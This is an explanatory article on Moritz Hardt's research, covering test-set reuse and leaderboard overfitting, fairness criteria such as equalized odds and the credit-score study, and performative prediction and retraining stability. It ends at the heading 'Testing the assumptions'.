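# Moritz Hardt on Fairness, Performative Prediction and the Science of Benchmarks

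## Moritz Hardt's career and how prediction models are trained and tested

Moritz Hardt is a computer scientist and a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany. He works on machine learning, the study of programs that learn rules from data, and mostly studies what happens when those rules are applied to people. His research includes a criterion for whether a predictor's errors are distributed fairly across groups and a theory of predictions that change the outcomes they predict. More recently he has studied benchmarks, the public tests researchers use to score and rank models. All of this work builds on a few ideas about how to train a predictor and test whether it works.

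### Career and disclosed interests

Hardt earned his doctorate at Princeton in 2011 with a dissertation on privacy and fairness in the classification of sensitive data. He worked at IBM Research and Google, then moved to the University of California, Berkeley, where he became an associate professor. He joined the Max Planck institute part-time in July 2021 and full-time in January 2022, and founded its department "Social Foundations of Computation". In the press release on his appointment, idw's *Social perspective on computer science at the center of research*, he traces his interest in social questions to his early work on privacy and complains that "computer science had neglected society". He also co-founded the Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, according to the Simons Foundation's *Moritz Hardt, Ph.D*.

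Hardt lists his corporate ties of the past ten years on a personal web page. He worked full-time for Google from 2015 to 2017, then consulted for it at 20% until 2019. He next consulted for Twitter, also at 20%, until 2021, and Twitter gave unrestricted research funding, administered by Berkeley, in 2019 and 2020. The newest entry is grubel, a company he co-founded in 2026 with the machine learning researcher Reinhard Heckel. Tech.eu (2026) describes it as a research lab in Munich and Tübingen that builds AI systems for individual legal matters, and reports a first funding round of €3 million in September 2026. Heckel says in Raising.fi's *Grubel Raises €3 Million to Innovate Legal AI* (2026) that part of the product is testing whether the system's work meets the required standard. Hardt therefore has a commercial stake in a product that depends on evaluating AI, which is also the subject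 of his current academic work.

### From patterns to decisions

Hardt and Recht's (2021) graduate textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, begins with a table that the astronomer Edmund Halley made in 1693. Halley used records of births and deaths from the city of Breslau to estimate how many people of each age were alive there: about 1,000 in their first year, 855 in their second, and so on. From this he could work out a fair price for a life annuity, a contract that pays a fixed sum every year until the buyer dies. The English crown was then selling annuities at fourteen times the yearly payout regardless of the buyer's age, which was too cheap for the young and too expensive for the old. Halley could set a price from the pattern in past cases without a theory of why people die.

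The book follows the same route. Its first half covers how to find patterns and how to tell whether they hold for new cases. The second half is about action and includes chapters on causal inference (estimating what an intervention would do) and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from the results of its own actions). Hardt and Recht think a prediction becomes useful only once someone acts on it, but they point out that the action can alter later data. Hardt's work on performative prediction starts from this problem.

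The chapter between the two halves covers datasets, a subject that theoretical courses tend to skip. In it, Hardt and Recht trace the history of the shared dataset. They write that splitting data into one part for training and another for testing was an old habit, but that reusing the same split as a public benchmark was new in the late 1980s and changed the field.

### Predictors, loss and risk

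One of the book's examples is guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The *distribution* of the population is the frequency of each combination of ring count and sex. A *predictor* is a rule that turns a ring count into a guess. *Loss* is a number assigned to each guess, in the simplest case 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and *risk* is the average loss over the population. With this loss, the risk is the share of snails that the rule gets wrong.

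Someone who knew the whole distribution could build the best predictor by choosing the more common sex at each ring count. For Hardt and Recht's snails, that means "male" up to eight rings and "female" from nine. The rule is often wrong because males and females are almost equally common at most ring counts. A better algorithm would not help, because ring counts carry little information about sex.

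In practice, people have only a sample of labelled cases from the distribution, and training means searching for a predictor with low average loss on that sample. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early trained predictor, the Perceptron, in 1957. It sorted images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes by multiplying each pixel by a weight, adding up the results and checking the sign of the sum. After every mistake it shifted the weights a little. Modern neural networks have far more weights, but the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, belongs to the same family as Rosenblatt's. Developers train language models in stages. In *pretraining*, they fit the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In *fine-tuning*, they train it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a task or a style of answer.

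### Why a fresh test set gives a trustworthy score

A low loss on the training data doesn't show that a predictor will work on new data. A program that stored every training example and repeated its label would score perfectly on the training data but be useless on a new snail. Practitioners therefore keep some labelled data out of training, called the *test set* or *holdout*, and score the finished predictor on it.

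Suppose a predictor's true accuracy is 80%. On each fresh test example it has an 80% chance of being right, so its measured accuracy behaves like the share of heads in a long run of tosses of a weighted coin. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far that share can stray. For n examples, the chance of missing the truth by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). With k predictors, the chance that at least one of them misses is at most k times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the bound in this form:

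2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Set this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ, solve for ε, and the result is a margin that covers all k predictors at once:

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

The usual test set in MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits, has n = 10,000 examples. With δ = 0.05, a single model's measured accuracy lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the truth. The margin is about 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. It grows slowly because it depends on the number of models only through a logarithm.

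The guarantee holds only if the test examples are independent draws from the distribution that matters and researchers fix all k models before seeing any test scores.

### What goes wrong when scores guide the next model

In practice, teams rarely meet the second condition. A team trains a model, looks at its test score, changes something and looks again. The second model now depends on the first score, which depends on the quirks of those particular 10,000 examples. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point to common practices that create this dependence, such as tuning a training algorithm's settings, picking input features or deciding when to stop training. Hardt was one of the six authors.

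The formula still applies, but k must now count every model the team could have ended up with under any sequence of scores. If the team learns only one yes-or-no fact per round, there are up to 2^1000 possible final models after 1,000 rounds. The logarithm of that number is about 693, so the margin for the final model grows from 2.3 points to almost 19. Because the logarithm rises in proportion to the number of rounds, the margin grows like √(k/n), where k is the number of rounds rather than the number of possible models.

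That might be mere pessimism in the arithmetic, but Blum and Hardt describe an attack which shows that it isn't. The attacker needs no model at all, for a task with two possible labels:

1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score 50% or better.
3. For each test example, submit the label that most of the kept lists chose.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and a majority vote combines these small advantages. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 random lists, about 500 are kept, each right on roughly 50.4% of the labels. Their majority vote scores about 57%. Flipping every label in the rejected lists and including them in the vote raises the score to about 60%. On new data the method would score 50%, since it has learned nothing about the task.

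*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), which Hardt wrote with Vitaly Feldman and Roy Frostig, gives the worst-case error for any two-label problem as on the order of √(k/n), which is about 0.32 here. The expression leaves out a constant factor, so 0.32 indicates only the scale of the possible error. The simple attack reaches a quarter to a third of that, or 7 to 10 points, which is still more than the gap between many rival models.

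### Two remedies

To limit this problem, Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning contests, keeps a second secret test set for the final ranking and restricts how often teams may submit. These measures protect the final result, but scores on the running leaderboard can still be inflated. Hardt worked on two methods that protect the reused data directly.

The first is the reusable holdout, in which Dwork and colleagues put a program between the analyst and the holdout data. Their Thresholdout algorithm compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that. If they are far apart, meaning that the model has overfitted the training data, the analyst gets the holdout average with calibrated random noise added.

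The guarantee comes from differential privacy, the field in which Hardt first became interested in social questions. An analysis is differentially private if its output hardly depends on any single record. Privacy researchers want this so that nobody can learn about one person from the output. It also protects a test set, because an analyst cannot fit a model to the quirks of the examples if the answers barely depend on any one of them. The property holds over a long series of questions in which each builds on the last, although it weakens as the series continues. Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, as long as the analyst overfits no more than about n² times. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) adds that users need not understand differential privacy, since they query the holdout much as they always have.

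The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method for leaderboards, is simpler and reveals less information. A team sees a new score only if its submission beats its previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the board shows the old best again. Since scores run from 0 to 1, a margin of 0.01 allows only about 100 improvements, however many submissions the team makes. This limits the number of models the feedback could have led the team to, so the counting argument applies again. For k submissions and n examples, the error is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). Leaving out constants, that is about 0.09 for 1,000 submissions and 10,000 examples, compared with 0.32 for an ordinary leaderboard. With 10,000 submissions, the Ladder's figure is still about 0.10, while the ordinary leaderboard's, √(k/n), is 1, the full range of scores.

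The tradeoff, which Blum and Hardt accept deliberately, is that most submissions never get an accurate score of their own. Hardt and Jonathan Ullman had shown in 2014 that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² models when each may depend on earlier scores. That result does not rule out the easier goal of accurately scoring only the best model so far, which is all a leaderboard needs.

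Blum and Hardt also reran a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 submissions, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The ranking was nearly the same, apart from a few swaps in the top ten that were not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the Ladder would not spoil an honest competition. It is weaker evidence that the Ladder prevents overfitting, because the original leaderboard had hardly overfitted.

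### The rule that practitioners ignored

That last detail is typical. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* that Hardt wrote with Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, collects the official advice on test data. The examples run from a 1973 textbook's warning against "training on the testing data" to a standard 2017 text's recommendation to keep the test set in a "vault" until the very end of the analysis. In practice, researchers have run tens of thousands of evaluations on popular test sets. When the US defence research agency DARPA began grading speech recognition on shared data in the 1980s, researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour.

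Leaderboards run this way mostly did not fill up with models that merely fitted the test set, although in theory they could have. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), including Hardt, compared the running and final rankings of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Speech recognition and image classification also improved greatly, even though textbooks forbade this way of testing. Blum and Hardt had suggested one possible reason, that researchers who care only about clearly beating the previous best are in effect running the Ladder by hand, but nobody had designed the system that way. In *The emerging science of benchmarks*, Hardt (2024) wrote that researchers know little about these tests despite having done much with them.

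## Equal opportunity as a test of fairness in prediction

A predictor with low risk over a whole population can still make most of its mistakes on one part of it. For example, among people who would have repaid a loan, a bank might turn down members of one ethnic group much more often than members of another. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed a way to measure such differences and a way to remove them from a predictor after training. They call the characteristic on which a decision should not discriminate, such as race or sex, the *protected attribute*.

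### Two simpler rules

Keeping the protected attribute out of the data is the most obvious rule, but it fails because other features often reveal the attribute. *Classification*, another chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), notes that visiting pinterest.com had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit is weak evidence, but the many such hints in a long browsing history can together identify a person's gender fairly reliably. A model trained without the attribute can therefore infer it and make much the same decisions as one trained with it.

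Another common rule, *demographic parity*, requires equal acceptance rates. Write A for the group (0 or 1), Y for the true outcome (1 if the person would repay) and Ŷ for the prediction (1 for acceptance). Demographic parity then means:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Hardt and colleagues object that a bank could satisfy this rule by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen without bad intent if the bank has little data on one group. The rule also forbids perfect prediction whenever the groups repay at different rates. If half of one group and a fifth of the other would repay, a bank that lent to exactly those people would break the rule.

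### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

*Equalized odds* compares people who have the same outcome. The bank must accept the same share of each group among those who would repay, and the same share of each group among those who would default:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 1, the formula requires the groups to have equal true positive rates, and for y = 0, equal false positive rates. *Equal opportunity* keeps only the condition for y = 1, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group, while the chance may differ between groups for people who would default. A perfect predictor meets both conditions because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group.

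In "Fairness Through Awareness" (2012), Hardt, Cynthia Dwork and three other researchers proposed treating similar people similarly, which requires someone to define how similar any two people are for the task at hand. The 2016 criteria use the recorded outcome instead, so nobody has to define similarity, but they constrain only group averages and guarantee nothing for any individual.

### Adjusting a trained predictor

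Hardt and his co-authors enforce the criteria by *post-processing*, which adjusts a trained model's predictions without changing the model itself. For each decision, the method needs the model's prediction and the person's group. Setting it up also requires labelled cases to estimate how often each combination of prediction, group and true outcome occurs.

The adjustment for each group consists of two probabilities: p, the chance of accepting someone whom the model accepted, and q, the chance of accepting someone whom it rejected. If TPR and FPR are the model's true and false positive rates in that group, the new rates are:

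new TPR = p · TPR + q · (1 − TPR)

new FPR = p · FPR + q · (1 − FPR)

Setting p = 1 and q = 0 keeps the model as it is, and p = 0 with q = 1 reverses every decision. Setting both to 0 rejects everyone, and setting both to 1 accepts everyone. On a graph with the false positive rate on one axis and the true positive rate on the other, these four choices give the corners of a parallelogram. The pairs of rates achievable for the group are exactly the points in this parallelogram.

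Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the solution must lie where their parallelograms overlap. The problem has four unknowns, two probabilities for each group. The expected loss and the equality conditions are linear in these unknowns, so minimizing the loss is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

Suppose that the two groups are of equal size, half of each is qualified, and both kinds of mistake cost the same. The model has true and false positive rates of 0.8 and 0.2 in group 0, and of 0.6 and 0.2 in group 1. Group 1's parallelogram lies entirely inside group 0's, so group 0 can match group 1's rates but group 1 cannot match group 0's. The best shared point is 0.6 and 0.2. To get there, group 0's probabilities must satisfy:

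0.8p + 0.2q = 0.6

0.2p + 0.8q = 0.2

The solution is p = 0.733 and q = 0.067. The bank accepts 73.3% of the group 0 applicants the model accepted and 6.7% of those the model rejected, chosen at random. Decisions for group 1 do not change.

Many lenders have a score rather than just a yes-or-no prediction, so they can satisfy equal opportunity with one fixed threshold per group. Equalized odds usually still requires some randomness. In at least one group, the lender accepts everyone above a high threshold, rejects everyone below a low one and decides at random for those in between.

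### The levelling-down objection

With 1,000 applicants in each group, the original model accepts 400 of the 500 qualified people in group 0, and the adjusted rule accepts only 300. The adjustment helps nobody in group 1 and lowers overall accuracy from 75% to 70%.

Philosophers call this levelling down, and Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that it is common and rarely defensible. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital could reclassify some borderline Black patients as high-risk, which would catch more cancers but also cause more false alarms. At some point, reclassifying more patients would reduce accuracy too much, and the hospital could close the remaining gap only by also missing more cancers in white patients, which would help nobody.

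They also ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap closed partly because the better-off group's rate fell. A user could easily miss this, because fairness reports tend to give only the difference between the groups, not each group's rate. Mittelstadt and his co-authors would instead set a minimum rate that every group must reach. In the worked example, a minimum true positive rate of 0.8 would leave decisions for group 0 unchanged and have the bank accept half of the group 1 applicants whom the model rejected. But group 1's false positive rate would then rise from 0.2 to 0.6.

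How far equal opportunity levels down depends on how the two kinds of mistake are weighted. If they count equally, the best equal-opportunity solution in the example also lowers group 0's true positive rate to 0.6. If turning away a qualified person counts one and a half times as much as accepting an unqualified one, the best solution raises group 1's rate to 0.8 instead, although equalized odds would still lower group 0's rate.

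Hardt and colleagues accept the loss and regard it as an incentive. Without a fairness requirement, a company may not bother to predict well for a small group, and the group's qualified members are harmed as a result. With the requirement, the company loses money instead, which it can recover by collecting better data. This argument is reasonable for a lender's profits but much weaker for the hospital, where the loss falls on patients whose cancer is missed. It also fits awkwardly with their advice to use post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option, because by then the company can do little to respond to the incentive.

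### The credit-score study

To see what each rule would cost a lender, Hardt and his co-authors used 301,536 credit scores from 2003, on a scale of 300 to 850. They compared Asian, black, Hispanic and white borrowers, and counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. That is the rate at a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. Lending to a defaulter therefore costs this lender about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as turning away someone who would not have defaulted.

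| Rule | What the thresholds must achieve | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | The most profitable threshold in each group | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of non-defaulters qualifies in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The same share of non-defaulters, and of defaulters, qualifies in each group | 80.2% |
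| Demographic parity | The same share of all people qualifies in each group | 69.8% |

Under the race-blind and maximum-profit rules, black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than other non-defaulters. Demographic parity reversed the pattern. Equal opportunity cost 7.2% of the maximum profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because the score predicts best for white borrowers, and the lender has to treat every group as imprecisely as the one the score predicts worst.

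No bank changed its lending for this study. The researchers also chose default on any account as the outcome because its higher rate makes the two criteria easier to tell apart. Default on a new loan is far rarer (about 2% at the same cutoff). The order of the rules is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

### The conflict with calibration

Equalized odds concerns how often the bank approves applicants who would repay and how often it approves those who would not. A loan officer usually wants to know the reverse, how likely an approved applicant is to repay. Suppose a model satisfies equalized odds by approving, in both groups, 80% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not. In a group where half would repay, the bank approves 40% of the group who would repay and 10% who would not, so 80% of approvals end in repayment. In a group where a fifth would repay,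 it approves 16% who would repay and 16% who would not, so only 50% of approvals end in repayment. To raise that to 80% without turning away more good borrowers, the bank would have to cut the second group's false positive rate from 20% to 5%, which violates equalized odds.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this conflict is general. They consider scores expressed as probabilities. A score is *calibrated* if, among the people in each group who receive a score of 70%, about 70% turn out positive. They add two conditions that resemble equalized odds: actual positives must have the same average score in both groups, and so must actual negatives.

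The reason takes only a little algebra. Let μ be the share of positives in a group, x the average score of its positives and y the average score of its negatives. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to μ, so:

μ = μx + (1 − μ)y, and therefore μ / (1 − μ) = y / (1 − x)

If both groups have the same x and y, they must also have the same μ, unless x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and his co-authors also show that satisfying the three conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

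The theorem explains how both sides could be right in a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica showed that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. The theorem holds for any method of assigning scores, so human judges face the same choice, but it does not settle which condition to give up. Hardt and colleagues would give up calibration. In their view, calibration indicates that a score makes the best predictive use of the protected attribute, not that it protects anyone from discrimination.

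### Different causes behind the same statistics

Hardt and his co-authors also prove a limit of their own approach. In one example, an insurer knows each applicant's driving record and great-great-grandfather's profession. The profession is relevant to accidents only because it reveals the applicant's ethnic group. If accident rates differ between groups, the most accurate score combines the driving record with a bonus or penalty for ancestry, which looks like profiling. In another example, loan repayment depends only on income, and income differs between groups. The most accurate score is then income alone, which looks far less objectionable.

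They construct numerical versions of the two cases in which group, outcome and most accurate score have exactly the same joint distribution. Any test that uses only these statistics must give the same result in both cases, and equalized odds rejects the score in both. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the cases, because they differ in what causes what. In the lending case, correcting the score to satisfy equalized odds amounts to adjusting people's incomes according to their group. They conclude that a violation is a reason to investigate but does not prove discrimination, and that passing the test does not prove fairness.

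### Does fairness have to be part of training?

Post-processing is convenient, but it can't recover information that the model ignored. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017), which Srebro co-wrote after the 2016 paper, describes a population in which group membership matches the outcome with probability 1 − ε and a single other feature matches it with probability 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.05, group membership matches the outcome 95% of the time and the feature 90%. A model trained only to minimize errors will predict from the group and ignore the feature. To satisfy equalized odds, post-processing can then do no better than treat everyone alike, which is right half the time. Predicting from the feature alone would have satisfied equalized odds with 90% accuracy.

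Woodworth and his co-authors conclude that training has to account for fairness. The 2016 paper had proved that post-processing is close to optimal if it starts from a nearly ideal probability score. The example is consistent with this because its model outputs only yes or no. An ideal score would use both pieces of information, and a different threshold for each group would then recover the feature exactly. They answer that, in general, nobody can learn the ideal score from finite data. They also give examples in which restricting training to simple models causes the same failure, even when training produces a score.

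In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether real data look like this. They trained 11,000 models across 11 evaluations drawn from six datasets. In the five main datasets, the task is to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance coverage from US census data. For each evaluation they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, with randomly chosen settings.

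Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing in two ways. Rival methods were usually allowed a small gap in error rates, while post-processing had to remove it completely, and the rivals often started from a better underlying model. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a version of post-processing that allows a gap of any chosen size. They also "unprocessed" every model by choosing new thresholds for each group to maximize accuracy without regard for fairness, which shows how good the underlying scores are. They then took the most accurate unprocessed model and post-processed it to every level of fairness.

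On every dataset, that one model matched or beat all the others at every level, within the margin of statistical error. However, on three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model had come from a fairness method, so training with such methods sometimes produced better scores. Cruz and Hardt found only that it was unnecessary to accept the trade-off between fairness and accuracy that those methods set. They tested only data in tables, where standard algorithms probably come close to the ideal score, and they leave open whether the result holds for images and text.

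Later work mostly supports post-processing, with conditions:

- *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) proves that it achieves the best possible worst-case error when the task is to predict a number under demographic parity. That is a different criterion from equalized odds.
- *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) reports that combining fairness training with post-processing usually gave results between those of the two methods alone. Woodworth and his co-authors had proposed such a combination.
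- *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares methods on artificial data generated under differential privacy. Equalized-odds post-processing behaved steadily at all privacy levels, although another post-processing method reduced disparities more consistently.
- Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's post-processing tool in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to education. It reduced the gap in acceptance rates in 9 of 14 cases where the gap had been large, but widened it in 3 of 4 where there had been almost none.

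Narla had set the thresholds on the training data. Each of the five failures among the large gaps disappeared when the thresholds were set on held-out data or when very small groups were left out. Cruz and Hardt had used separate validation data from the start. The failures are therefore a reason to fit thresholds carefully, but they provide little evidence about whether fairness belongs in training, since Narla tested no rival method.

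### When a fairness rule harms the group it protects

All of these comparisons measure errors at the moment of decision. A loan also changes the borrower's finances, and Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, a team that included Hardt, asked what fairness rules do to a group one step later. In their model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. The change in a group's average score is:

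Δμ = Σ π(x) · τ(x) · Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that the bank lends to someone with that score, and Δ(x) is the expected change in score for a borrower. People who get no loan keep their score.

The team ran simulations on the same 2003 credit data, this time limited to black and white borrowers. Repayment added 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default took away 150, so a loan raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. A bank that cares only about profit is then stricter than the borrowers' interest requires, so it may lend too little, but it does not lower a group's average score.

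With the loss ratio of four, demographic parity led the bank to lend to so many black applicants who could not repay that the group's average score fell. Equal opportunity did not lower the score, and its effect was close to that of seeking profit alone. With a loss ratio of ten, no rule caused a decline. But Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity can also cause over-lending under some conditions, and that under others it gives the disadvantaged group fewer loans than a profit-seeking bank would.

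They add that a fairness rule that raises lending to the disadvantaged group is more likely to help if the bank systematically underestimates that group's ability to repay, because the bank then lends it too little to begin with. When a bank can predict the effect of its loans, they suggest directly maximising the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. This requires an accurate model of how loans affect people, which is harder to obtain than error rates. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a model with unfair long-term effects below a level the user sets.

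The model covers one round of lending, and the bank does not retrain on the scores it has changed. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, describes delayed impact as a case of performative prediction without the formal framework.

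## Performative prediction, or predictions that change what they predict

Hardt and three co-authors first released *Performative Prediction* in 2020 (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021). The paper studies what happens when a bank, unlike the one in *Delayed Impact*, retrains its model on data that its own decisions have changed. In the opening example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely. If the customer does default, the bank's records will seem to confirm the forecast, even though the forecast helped cause the default.

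They call such predictions *performative*. A prediction can also make itself false. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a driving route that is recommended as the fastest and then becomes congested because many drivers take it.

### Stable and optimal models

Ordinary training assumes one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a *distribution map*, D(θ). Here θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying the model with those parameters. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it produces:

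PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

In this formula, z is a single case (features and outcome), ℓ is the loss and E is the average. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all:

θ_PO = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A *performatively stable* model has the lowest risk on the data that result from its own deployment:

θ_PS = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_PS)

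Stability is much easier to verify than optimality, because a team only has to compare candidate models on the data it already has from the deployed model. To find the optimum, it has to know how each candidate would do on the data that deploying that candidate would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues show that their framework includes *strategic classification*, in which people alter their features to get a better result. Hardt and three co-authors had studied this problem in 2016. A loan applicant with features x chooses new features x′ that maximize u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x), the benefit of a better score minus the cost of the change. The bank then sees x′, but the applicant is no more likely to repay than before. The performatively optimal model is the bank's best choice if it must move first and knows that applicants will respond. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium.

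### When retraining settles down

Companies usually deal with shifting data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues analyse an idealized version, *repeated risk minimization*:

1. Deploy the current model.
2. Collect data from the distribution it produces.
3. Find the model with the lowest average loss on those data.
4. Deploy that model and start again.

The deployed model is stable if step 3 returns it unchanged, but this may never happen. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error. The outcome is always 0 if θ is at least ½ and always 1 if θ is below ½. A team that deploys θ = 1 observes only zeros, so it retrains to θ = 0. It then observes only ones and retrains to θ = 1. This cycle repeats forever, with the largest possible loss of 1 in every round. No stable model exists here, but θ = ½ is optimal, with a loss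 of ¼.

In this example, a tiny change in the model near ½ reverses every outcome. The paper's main theorem rules out such jumps. It has three conditions:

- *The loss is γ-strongly convex.* As a function of the parameters, the loss curves upwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. It therefore has a single lowest point.
- *The loss is β-smooth.* The slope of the loss changes gradually, at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data change.
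- *The distribution map is ε-sensitive, with ε below γ/β.* If the parameters move by some distance, the distribution moves by at most ε times that distance. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement of a distribution by the earth mover's distance, which is the least amount of probability, multiplied by how far it has to travel, that turns one distribution into the other.

Under these conditions, each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from a unique stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. If this factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. In the proof, a change in the model shifts the data, which moves the lowest point of the loss, but a sharply curved loss keeps that point from moving far.

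The paper also shows by counterexample that retraining can fail if any one condition is missing. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues proved that the rate cannot be improved for plain retraining. They also found that training on the average of the last two rounds of data can help. Under related assumptions, this method still works when reactions push the corresponding factor up to about 1.155, while plain retraining can fail above 1.

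### A coin that responds to its forecast

Stable and optimal models can differ even when retraining works perfectly. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θX. The true chance is ½ + μX + εθX, so the forecast pulls the outcome towards itself with strength ε. With squared error as the loss, the performative risk works out as:

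PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

Retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, so the stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged, has θ = μ/(1 − ε). The risk formula is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The table gives the chances of heads when X = +1 and μ and ε are both 0.2.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance of heads | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 |
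| Retrained once | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retrained twice | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| Retrained three times | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.1877 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 1/3 | 83.3% | 76.7% | about 0.1833 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated, since it predicts 75% and heads come up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83.3%, which raises the actual chance of heads to 76.7%. Its prediction is too high, but the coin becomes slightly easier to predict, which lowers the risk by more than the miscalibration raises it. The model with the lowest performative risk can therefore be less well calibrated to the outcomes it brings about than a stable model is.

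### A settled model can be the worst one

The gap is small for the coin, and a theorem in the 2020 work shows that, in general, stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L measures how fast the loss can change with the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that L is often so large that this limit excludes nothing. They also construct a problem in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model.

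In a simple version of their problem, θ lies between −1 and 1, every data point equals 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. Both γ and β are 1, so the sensitivity of 0.75 satisfies the theorem's condition and retraining converges. Each round multiplies θ by 0.75, so a team that starts at 1 moves to 0.75, then 0.5625, and so on toward 0. The performative risk is −0.25θ², which is lowest when θ is 1 or −1 and highest when θ is 0, so retraining moves the team from an optimal model toward the worst one.

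Its tests would not reveal this in advance. On the data that the first model produces, that model has a loss of −0.25 and its replacement has a better loss of −0.281. After the replacement is deployed, the data shift and its loss rises to −0.141. In every round, the new model beats the old one on current data, then does worse after deployment than the old one had done.

A model that retraining no longer changes suits the data it produces, but another model might do far better on the data that it would produce. To find out, a team has to deploy something different to part of the population or estimate how people would respond. Miller and colleagues propose the second approach, which is to estimate the distribution map and then choose the model with the lowest predicted performative risk. Under an extra condition on the map, this risk is certain to be convex, and so free of misleading low points,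 only if ε is at most γ/(2β), which is half the limit for retraining. They built their bad example, which lies between the two limits, to prove that the problem is possible, so it doesn't indicate how often real systems have it.

### Testing the assumptions

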